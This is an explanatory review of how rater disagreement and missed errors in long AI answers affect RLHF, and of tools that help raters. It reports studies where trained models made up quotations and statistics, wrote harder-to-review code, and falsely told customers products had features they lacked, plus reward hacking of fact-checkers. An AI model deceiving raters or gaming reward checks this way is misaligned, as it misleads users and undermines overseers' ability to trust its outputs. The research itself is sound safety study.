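In a preference comparison, raters who find no error still have to choose. Suppose two answers have 40 claims each, one answer has a single false claim and the other has none, and raters check five claims per answer. If raters who miss the error guess, two raters agree 51% of the time. If they instead pick the answer that looks more thorough, and that is the flawed one half the time, they agree 89% of the time and kappa is 0.78. If the answers had ten claims each and raters still checked five, kappa would be 0.5. So if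 raters prefer the same surface feature, both agreement and kappa can rise with length while their accuracy falls.

### Agreement on short and long texts

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly the same verdict as the first version of the model, which is whether an answer contains any false claim. One person labelled 900 answers that three small AI models had written to 300 quiz-style questions, and failed any answer with a single wrong name, date or number. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 90% of them.

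The raters' kappa was 0.83 on complete answers and 0.75 on the longest answers, which had hit the length limit and broken off mid-text. The model predicts lower agreement on longer answers. But only 87 of the doubly labelled answers had broken off, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.73 to 0.91 and 0.61 to 0.86), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The comparison with AI judges, which uses all 900 answers, shows a much clearer pattern, with disagreement rising as answers get longer. The three AI models that agreed best with the first person disagreed with that person on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, or about 24 words. The rate was 18–19% for complete answers of at least 96 tokens and 20–23% for answers that had been cut off. Disagreement also rose steadily with length for the other four AI judges.

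These figures don't show how often two people would disagree, or whether the person or the AI was wrong, because the person could have missed an error that the AI caught. The longest answers also came mostly from one set of questions. Three quarters of the answers that broke off were replies to questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, and the two people agreed least on that set (kappa 0.69 across all lengths, compared with 0.80 and 0.83 on the other two). Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore be due to difficult questions.

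Longer answers also contain more to disagree about. Suppose an AI judge and a person disagree about 4.5% of 32-token passages, and a 128-token answer consists of four such passages. If the disagreements are independent, the chance of at least one in the longer answer is 1 − 0.955⁴, or about 17%, which is close to what Valjakka and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough because many of the short answers had fewer than 32 tokens, but it shows that disagreement over whole answers can nearly quadruple even if raters judge each claim just as well.

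Unsuitable instructions can increase the effect of length. Valjakka and colleagues also tried telling the AI judges to flag anything that a short reference answer did not support. The judges then flagged many true details just because the reference didn't mention them. When the researchers cut the extra details, the share of correct answers flagged by mistake fell from 53% to 23%. This is one of the few tests that compare longer and shorter versions of the same answers, and it shows that extra true detail can cause disagreement when the judge and the person apply different standards. Human raters with vague instructions could have the same problem.

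In *The Next Chapter* (2023), online workers rated stories for qualities such as coherence and fluency. They agreed most on five-sentence stories and least on texts of more than 20 sentences. The short and long texts came from different datasets, so subject and style may explain the gap as well as length does.

Length doesn't always affect how much raters agree. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, and length did not explain the larger differences between raters. They scored longer texts as more subjective on average, but did not disagree noticeably more about them. As with relevance, people can often judge tone from almost any part of a text.

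### One verdict or many

A rater who gives one score to a long text has to find the errors and decide how much each one matters, so two raters can find the same errors and still give different scores. Researchers have tried to reduce this disagreement by asking raters to judge each sentence or clause separately.

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on AI summaries of at least 150 words. Only 44 included human ratings of such summaries, and only 12 of those reported how well the raters agreed. They then collected two kinds of ratings for 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. Three raters scored each summary as a whole for how faithful it was to the source. Three raters also judged every clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses judged faithful.

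For the stories, the typical spread between raters (the standard deviation) fell from 18.5 points on a 100-point scale for whole summaries to 6.8 for clauses. For the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. When the researchers prevented the AI models from copying long phrases from the articles, it fell less, from 11.7 to 9.3.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses, and one rater marks the third and seventh as false while another marks the twelfth and eighteenth. Both give the summary 90 points, so their scores don't differ, but they don't agree on any error. Averaging many small judgments also reduces the effect of random mistakes. For the stories, the researchers took the whole-summary scores from an earlier project with different raters, which could also explain some of the difference.

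People can agree about individual clauses, as a separate test showed. Krishna and colleagues planted errors in 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters judged 93% correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. They took about 41 seconds per clause and could look up everything in the source text, which made their task easier than checking a chatbot's claims against the internet.

Krishna and colleagues also estimated from their data what would happen if each rater judged only a random half of the clauses, with a different half for each rater. The spread between raters rose by 30–40%. On the biomedical summaries, when raters judged 30% of the clauses or fewer, they differed more than raters who scored the whole summary. This resembles the model, where raters disagree because they have checked different claims. The ranking of summaries changed much less. Scores from half the clauses had a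 rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order).

Doctors show a similar pattern for correctness but not for relevance. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) paid six doctors $25 an hour to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors had written a third of the answers, and two AI models had written the rest. Three of the six raters judged each answer. They rated some answers as a whole and others by judging up to six randomly chosen sentences, each shown within the full answer. The table gives the kappa between raters and how often raters gave the same verdict when they saw an answer again at the end of the study. The ranges reflect two ways of counting the sentence ratings.

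| Quality judged | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, by sentence | Same verdict on repeat, whole answer | Same verdict on repeat, by sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 | 97% | 86% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 | 86% | 64% |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 | 47% | 67% |

Relevance is hard to judge one sentence at a time. One patient asked what causes ringworm, and GPT-4's answer ended with a sentence on antifungal treatment. A doctor could call that sentence irrelevant because the patient asked about causes, or relevant because someone who asks about ringworm probably has it. Doctors who disagree about that sentence can still agree that the answer as a whole addresses the question.

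The high kappa for correctness is less impressive than it looks, because the physicians rated almost everything as correct. Their average scores were between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1 when they judged by sentence. Bologna and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes guessing raters would use every verdict equally often. On this measure, two raters who each marked 97% of answers as correct at random would score 0.88 for yes-or-no verdicts. The physicians surely did better than that, but the figure can't show how well they agreed on the few sentences that were wrong.

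In the repeat test, physicians gave the same correctness rating again more often when they rated the answer as a whole. But each physician re-rated only six answers in each format, and Bologna and colleagues don't consider the differences statistically reliable.

Rating an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole, so each rating cost about $3.19 instead of $1.66. To save money, a developer could have raters judge only three sentences. Ratings based on three sentences had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and the researchers estimate that rating three sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer.

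Judging three sentences is enough to compare the average quality of several AI models, but not to catch a rare error. If one sentence out of six is false, a rater who judges three at random has a 50% chance of never seeing it. Krishna and colleagues give a similar warning about texts with very few errors, and current AI models write text with far fewer errors than the summaries they studied.

Neither study compared agreement on short and long texts. The summaries averaged just over 200 words and the medical answers about 80 to 130, so both are shorter than many current chatbot answers. The studies show that the number and type of verdicts can change agreement a lot even when the text stays the same. Comparing a short answer judged as a whole with a long one judged sentence by sentence would therefore confuse the effect of length with the effect of the rating method.

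### Close calls and differences in taste

Agreement can be low on research reports, which are some of the longest texts people compare. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five specialists, mostly computer scientists with PhDs, ranked reports that six AI systems wrote in answer to research questions. They ranked three reports at a time, which took 45 to 50 minutes. Two specialists ranked each set, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairs of reports.

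That figure is low partly because the specialists could declare ties. If one declared a tie and the other picked a winner, Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement. They write that giving these cases half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. But even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would raise agreement only to 77.5%, so they probably gave full credit instead. If so, the specialists picked opposite winners in about 17% of pairs.

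Agreement also depended on how close the reports were in quality. The specialists agreed on 73.1% of pairs from the best and worst of the six systems, but on only 55.3% of pairs from the two best. All the reports were long, so length alone can't explain the difference. The evidence is not strong, because each figure comes from only about 40 pairs if every combination of systems appeared equally often. Hwang and colleagues also used the same specialists' rankings to pick the best and worst systems, which would tend to exaggerate the gap.

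A person's verdict can change when two answers are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one answer only "slightly better" that the researchers left those pairs out of later tests. People who often disagree with themselves on close pairs are unlikely to agree with each other on them.

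Reading behaviour also suggests that close calls are a source of disagreement. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and had switched between the two answers more often. Apparently they were finding the choice difficult, not rushing.

Length may turn a clear choice between two answers into a close one. A wrong date is a serious flaw in a 50-word answer, but it may hardly affect a rater's opinion of a 2,000-word report that is otherwise good. If so, comparing only pairs of similar quality would remove part of the effect of length along with the effect of closeness. To separate the two, researchers would need to add text of equal quality to both answers in a pair and keep the error the same.

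Raters also disagree about how long an answer should be. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of the pairs that raters disagreed on in two collections of preference comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They recorded the likely causes of each disagreement, often more than one per pair. The amount of detail was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, while errors were a likely cause in 14% and 24%.

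In one disputed pair, the question was whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and the other 53. Raters who prefer different answers here may both have read every word and want different things. They disagree because the answers differ in length, and that difference can be just as large in a pair that takes two minutes to read as in one that takes an hour.

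Zhang and colleagues may have underestimated the role of errors, because they could record only the errors they noticed. If they and one of the raters both missed a false claim in a long answer, they would probably have attributed the disagreement to style. But their figures are a good reason not to assume that every disagreement about a long answer comes from a missed error.

Published agreement figures from different projects can't settle the question either. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, raters of short chat answers agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa. Hwang and colleagues list two other projects on AI research reports with much higher agreement, one with 84% and another with a kappa of 0.87. The raters, instructions and rules for ties differed too much to conclude that long reports are easier to agree on.

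Comparing agreement on short and long answers within a single collection would be more reliable. Researchers could do this with the individual ratings that Zhang and colleagues released for about 22,000 pairs. De Langis and colleagues left out the longest tenth of their pairs to reduce how much raters had to read, so their data are less suitable.

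## What does a model learn from raters who miss errors?

A model trained on ratings from people who miss most errors can learn to add claims it has little basis for, because the extra detail raises its score and the mistakes rarely lower it. A short calculation shows when this happens, and experiments with simulated raters have produced a similar result. In the best-known experiment with real people, training made wrong answers more convincing, but the experiment left out information that a careful developer would normally provide, so it is still unclear how much ordinary RLHF causes this problem.

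### When an unchecked claim pays

Suppose a model can add claims to an answer. Each claim earns 0.1 points for detail and has a 10% chance of being false. A false claim costs 2 points if the rater notices it. If the rater notices a share q of the false claims, the average gain from adding one more is

gain = 0.1 − (0.1 × 2 × q) = 0.1 − 0.2q.

Each added claim lowers an answer's score by 0.1 points if the rater notices every error, leaves it unchanged if the rater notices half, and raises it by 0.05 points if the rater notices a quarter.

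When a rater notices fewer errors, the model can also gain from adding claims it is less sure of. With the rater who notices every error, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being false is below 5%. With the rater who notices a quarter of errors, that limit rises to 20%, so training favours guesses that are wrong as often as one time in five.

Even the second rater scores true claims higher than false ones. A claim that is certainly true earns 0.1 points, while one that is certainly false loses 0.4 on average, so a model that can tell them apart does better by leaving the false one out. Missed errors therefore do most harm when the model is unsure, or when a false claim looks better than a true one. If an invented statistic earned 0.7 points because it looked authoritative, it would gain 0.2 points on average, even though it is always false.

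The incentive grows with length if the rater's time is fixed. A rater with time for only five checks again finds half an error on average, however long the answer is, so the expected penalty stays at one point. Each claim beyond the fifth adds 0.1 points without raising that penalty. Five added claims score −0.5 on average, ten score 0, 20 score +1 and 40 score +3.

If the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it can only learn how raters react to added claims on average. When raters notice a quarter of the errors, that reaction is mildly positive, so the reward model gives higher scores to answers with more claims, whether those claims are true or false.

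*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF often made answers longer, and that length explained much of the apparent improvement. The study used models from 2023, and it doesn't show that missed errors were the cause, since people may also prefer longer answers for being more complete. In practice, answers don't keep growing forever, because raters dislike padding and developers usually penalise a model for drifting far from its starting point.

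A longer answer can also reduce the penalty for an error that a rater may have noticed. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. One unsupported sentence should make the whole summary unfaithful. They had five AI models judge each sentence separately, then compared the human labels with the judgment of the worst sentence and with the average across all sentences. The labels followed the average more closely for all five AI judges on two of the four datasets, and for three of the five on the other two.

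The AI judges made mistakes, so an annotator checked a sample of summaries that people had called faithful even though all five judges objected to at least one sentence. Of the 78 disputed sentences, 61 were unsupported. If raters go by the share of sentences that are true, one false sentence lowers a three-sentence answer to 67% but a 20-sentence answer only to 95%. A model could then make up for a false sentence by adding true ones. Zhang, Feng and Zhou suggest that models trained on such labels may inherit the raters' bias, but they didn't train one to test this.

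### Why more raters don't solve the problem

Developers often combine several ratings of the same answer. This works well against random errors, which push some ratings up and others down. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction. Missed errors are systematic because they make a flawed answer look better than it is.

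Suppose 1,000 raters each notice a quarter of the false claims and deduct 2 points for each one they notice. Their average penalty for a false claim will be very close to 0.5 points, when it should be 2. Adding another 1,000 raters would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise.

When raters miss most errors, a majority vote catches even fewer than a single rater would. If five raters each have a 25% chance of noticing a false claim, at least three of them will notice it only 10% of the time. Acting on any error that at least one rater reports would catch it 76% of the time, but would also produce more false alarms. Both figures assume that raters miss errors independently. If all five skip the last paragraph, no way of combining their votes will reveal an error there.

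Shared working conditions, such as a tight deadline, could make raters miss the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the hypothesis that changes in raters' state during the work systematically distort their labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model and the trained model.

### An experiment with timed raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. They used two tasks for which they could check correctness. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens on average, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for that problem, 34 on average.

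They started from two small models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, and first trained both on examples of good work. They then applied RLHF with three different rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model predicted how people in an earlier experiment had judged similar arguments without a time limit.
- In a separate run on the same questions, a general reward model predicted votes on Chatbot Arena.
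- For programs, the reward was simply whether the program passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The last reward imitated a hurried reviewer. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program before giving a verdict. Whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively).

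The researchers recruited 35 people from the freelance platform Upwork to judge the answers to questions, and ten engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. They had trained a larger group and dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model. Judges had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

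A judge earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, the payment ranged from $1 for a confident wrong verdict to $9 for a confident correct one. These people therefore had a much better reason to look for errors than raters paid a flat fee.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but judges approved of more of their outputs. Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs. The table shows how often judges accepted wrong outputs and how often their verdicts were wrong overall.

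| Task and reward | Accepted wrong outputs, before RLHF | Accepted wrong outputs, after | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than a coin flip would have. The false positive rates come from roughly 100 wrong outputs in each version, so each increase could be about 13 points larger or smaller. Even so, all three are too large to be due to chance alone. Most individual judges also got worse, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

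People did not put less effort into evaluating the model's answers after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540).

The answers had become more persuasive. Before RLHF, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or quoted something irrelevant. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. On a question about free access to academic journals, the trained model made up quotations full of economic figures, and a judge wrote "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

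The programs changed in a similar way. One program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, down from 58% for the earlier version. Programs written after RLHF also tended to be more tangled, which made bugs harder to find by reading the code.

A further run suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. When these models answered questions, their arguments were often unconvincing, and judges frequently said they weren't sure.

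The experiment tests people who have too little time to read a long source text, and provides little evidence about long answers. Reading one passage would take about 16 minutes at average speed. In three minutes, a judge could read about a fifth of it, or less if they also read the question and the argument. The researchers don't report whether the arguments grew longer during RLHF. The arguments they print are usually a paragraph or two long, and the code limited programs to 384 tokens.

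The time limit also applied only to the final test. Neither the people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model nor Arena's voters had a deadline, so the experiment did not compare a model trained on hurried ratings with one trained on careful ratings.

### What the training left out

Wen and colleagues stressed that they used a standard training process and did nothing to encourage deception. Their result became a common example of RLHF going wrong on its own. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for instance, cites it as evidence that a model can learn to exploit people's biases.

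Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, dispute this description. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They then examined the code and found two serious problems in the question task.

The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o classified 89% of the training examples and 86% of the validation examples as having too little. It answered more than nine in ten of the questions correctly when given the full stories, so it was a reasonable choice for this check. In most cases, then, the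 model could only guess an answer and argue for it.

The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. They therefore couldn't check quotations or verify the chosen answer, and could only reward arguments for sounding plausible.

Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original run.

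To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues restored the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information. This test doesn't support so strong a claim, because changing the model or the prompts removed the pattern even though the information was still missing. The missing information does explain why accuracy couldn't improve.

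They also didn't repeat the part with human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and these might be just as convincing as those in the original experiment. They didn't rerun the task-specific reward model either, though it had the same weakness.

The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward for passing two easy tests was also the most similar of the three to a rating from someone who checks only a little.

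In a reply published alongside the critique, Wen and colleagues write that they deliberately made the rewards flawed to imitate flawed human supervision. They withheld the story from the reward model because a person with little time can't check a long source for every answer. They add that popular training software often shortens texts and that companies with less computing power may face the same limits. They also say they never instructed or rewarded the model to deceive anyone.

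The reply is fair on the last point, but a reward model with no access to the story is a poor imitation of a hurried person. Someone with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation or read the most relevant paragraph. In the earlier experiment that Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who couldn't read the story had a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. Wen and colleagues removed that check too, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one.

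The critique doesn't undermine the measurements of human judges. Even before the model went through RLHF, trained and motivated people with a few minutes per item accepted between 30% and 47% of its wrong outputs. After the model was trained with a reward that couldn't detect most errors, they accepted between 48% and 70%. It remains unknown how much worse people would do at judging a model from an ordinary RLHF process, where the model and the reward model both have the relevant text.

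### Ratings before and after the facts come out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism more cleanly in *RLHS* by changing only what the rater knew. In their simulated shop, a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could look up the features of three products, but the customer could see at most the prices. Another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and supplied the preference comparisons used to train the chatbot.

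In one version, the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended, and in the other, only after learning something about how the purchase had turned out. Separately from these ratings, the researchers scored each outcome: −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

When customers rated straight away, their satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution. When customers knew the outcome before rating, both satisfaction and value rose, and the chatbot said that none of the products qualified.

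Liang, Hu and colleagues examined the chatbots trained on immediate ratings more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). They controlled what Llama-3-8B knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it told customers that the product had the feature they wanted.

| What the chatbot knew | Said the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
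| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The increase was largest when the chatbot had no information, which fits the idea that missed errors mainly encourage guesses. But the chatbot also made many more claims that contradicted its own data. The researchers estimated what it "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and these changed much less than its claims did. The training apparently made the chatbot less likely to report what it knew, but not much worse at judging the facts.

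This is an extreme case. A customer who rates at once can't check any feature, so q in the opening calculation would be zero. The raters were AI models, and the chatbots were small and gave sales advice on invented products. The experiments show that withholding facts from the rater can be enough to cause the problem, but they can't show how large the problem is when the raters are people who check some of the claims.

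*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. If RLHF with such raters leads to worse behaviour than the best available, the system must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing real quality to show the rater that it did well, or both. Raters who don't finish reading a long answer have a similarly partial view.

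### Evidence from deployed systems

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. This shows that training can push a commercial product towards pleasing people even when that makes it less accurate, but it isn't direct evidence about missed factual errors, because a user can enjoy flattery without overlooking a wrong date.

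Paid raters may also have had little to do with the cases in which production systems learned to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept that this has happened but attribute it to training on feedback from users. Users who click an approval button don't have the instructions or the duty to check answers that paid raters have, even when the raters' deadline is short.

The most informative experiment would be to train two copies of a current model on the same answers, one with hurried ratings and one with careful ratings, and count the false claims each makes. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Developers could run it privately, but outsiders would struggle to infer the effect from released models because each has been through many kinds of training.

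### When software does the checking

Developers no longer depend only on human ratings to reward accuracy. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code. For factual writing, automatic checkers such as SAFE can look up each claim. Fatigue doesn't affect either method near the end of a long answer, but a model can still learn to exploit whatever the software doesn't check.

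*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that checking only the final answer during training led models to make more false statements in their reasoning, even in some cases where the final answer was right. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) found something similar in a medical system that looks up evidence before answering. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the system's correctness score by 0.60 points but lowered its factual support score by 0.43. Its overall quality score still rose from 3.42 to 3.65, so that score did not reflect the decline in factual support.

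Checking every claim creates the opposite incentive, which is to say very little. If the reward is the share of claims that the evidence supports, an answer with one safe claim scores 100%, while an answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 90%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that many earlier attempts to train for accuracy produced shorter and less detailed answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), an apparent gain in factual accuracy came largely from shorter outputs, which contained fewer statements that could be wrong.

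Developers can pay for detail as well, but then irrelevant facts may pay too. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined a reward whose main part is

S / (1 + T),

where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number with supporting evidence. An answer with four supported claims out of five scores 0.67, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, although the share of supported claims is the same. A true claim earns just as much when it has nothing to do with the question. The full reward includes a separate score for relevance, but it was too weak to change this.

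After training with this reward, 36% of the model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The reward may not have caused them, because the figure was 36% to 46% for every training method that produced long answers. The trained model also made slightly fewer claims per biography than the untrained one (25.4 vs. 27.6). The loophole exists, but the model had barely used it after a tenth as much training as in the original work.

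Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods of training for accuracy, all on Llama-3.1-8B, and none substantially improved on the untrained model. One method produced biographies with the highest share of supported claims because it had shortened them to about a sentence. The researchers used a small model and less training than the original projects, so the methods may work better at full scale.

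To compare the software with human judgment, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, the software was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Unlike hurried raters, who let false claims through, the software mostly erred by rejecting true ones, often because it couldn't find the evidence. Under the point values in the opening calculation, a checker that catches every false claim but also rejects one true claim in ten would make each added claim a loss of 0.28 points instead of 0.1. A model could learn to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

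An all-or-nothing reward may avoid some of these problems. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared a reward based on whether retrieved evidence reveals any error in the answer with one that scores each claim separately. In the paper's examples, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward corrected errors and kept the detail, while the model trained with claim-by-claim scoring wrote vaguer text.

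Human preferences can still be part of the reward. The reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist, a penalty for excessive length, and a score from a preference reward model, included to keep the answers readable. If raters' preferences count only towards readability, their missed errors should do less damage, though a preference for confident or detailed answers could still affect the total reward.

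AI graders can also replace people outright, as the simulated customers did in the shop. Using several graders doesn't guarantee independent opinions. *JABER* (2026) cites studies in which AI graders made many of the same mistakes, especially when they shared a model family, training data or instructions. If nine graders' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging the scores of 1.8 independent graders would. Averaging also doesn't reduce a preference for long answers that all nine share.

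## What helps raters find errors in long answers?

Raters find more errors when an AI model points out possible mistakes or collects evidence. But if the AI also gives a verdict, raters often adopt its mistakes. Its help can then raise their overall accuracy while they catch fewer of the errors it misjudges. Most experiments used short answers or single sentences. The evidence on whether shorter answers, rubrics or planted errors help is less direct. Skilled people with plenty of time still miss many errors.

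### AI critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked raters to list every flaw they could find in short summaries of texts about 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For half the tasks, raters also saw up to eight critiques from an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore. The writers of some summaries had planted a subtle flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

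The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each critique was valid. The valid share was about the same without help (73%) as with it (71%), but raters made more critiques with help, so they also made more invalid ones. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, based on those percentages.

The critiques added little to the time raters took, but the task was fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) puts the time needed to evaluate a summary at about ten minutes. Most of the AI's critiques were about something the summary had left out, so the experiment is weaker evidence that critiques help raters find false claims.

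McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested a stronger critic on computer code. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in those answers and described each one, so the researchers knew which bugs a reviewer should find. Other contractors, from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer, but CriticGPT found many more of the planted bugs.

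The researchers also used ordinary ChatGPT answers in which an earlier rater had found a bug. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. Their reviews were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and other contractors preferred them 60% of the time. But they were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. The contractors mainly helped by removing false alarms. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone.

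CriticGPT also found problems that raters had overlooked in real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on answers that one rater had called "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

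The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted a bad critique, so the two percentages don't show that critiques quadruple the number of errors found. The other 76% of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so a rater would spend a lot of time reading critiques that change little.

Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT made no significant difference to how often contractors chose the correct one of two solutions to a difficult programming problem. The contractors had 20 minutes and could not run either solution. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) lists other limits that matter for long answers. CriticGPT learned from fairly short answers and from errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, but some real mistakes are spread across an answer. Trainers also sometimes made labelling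 mistakes after seeing a problem that the AI had invented.

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but did not know which setting would produce the best training data. For a later tool that reviews programmers' code, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, chose to miss a few more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They weigh each comment roughly as follows, where p is the chance that it is right:

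benefit = p × cost saved − cost of verifying − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves a rater ten minutes of searching, every comment takes three minutes to verify, and a false alarm wastes another two. A comment then saves time on average only if it has more than about a 42% chance of being correct.

Programmers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the code review tool's comments. That suggests the comments are often useful, but it doesn't show how many bugs the tool misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee. A rater could likewise trust a long answer too much because an AI critic found no errors in it.

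### Letting software check the facts

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, compared human and AI raters on pairs of long factual answers. An AI model wrote both answers in each pair, and the researchers then added factual errors to one. Three non-expert raters judged every pair. They declared a tie in 18% of their judgments and chose the answer without the added errors in 77% of the rest. If they had broken ties by flipping a coin, they would have been right about 72% of the time.

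GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time when simply asked which was better, and 81% of the time with a web-search tool adapted from the fact-checker SAFE. Without searching, it reached 78% when given longer instructions to write its own answer first and compare. Adding the tool to those instructions raised its score only to 80%. Better instructions can therefore provide most of the improvement on answers like these.

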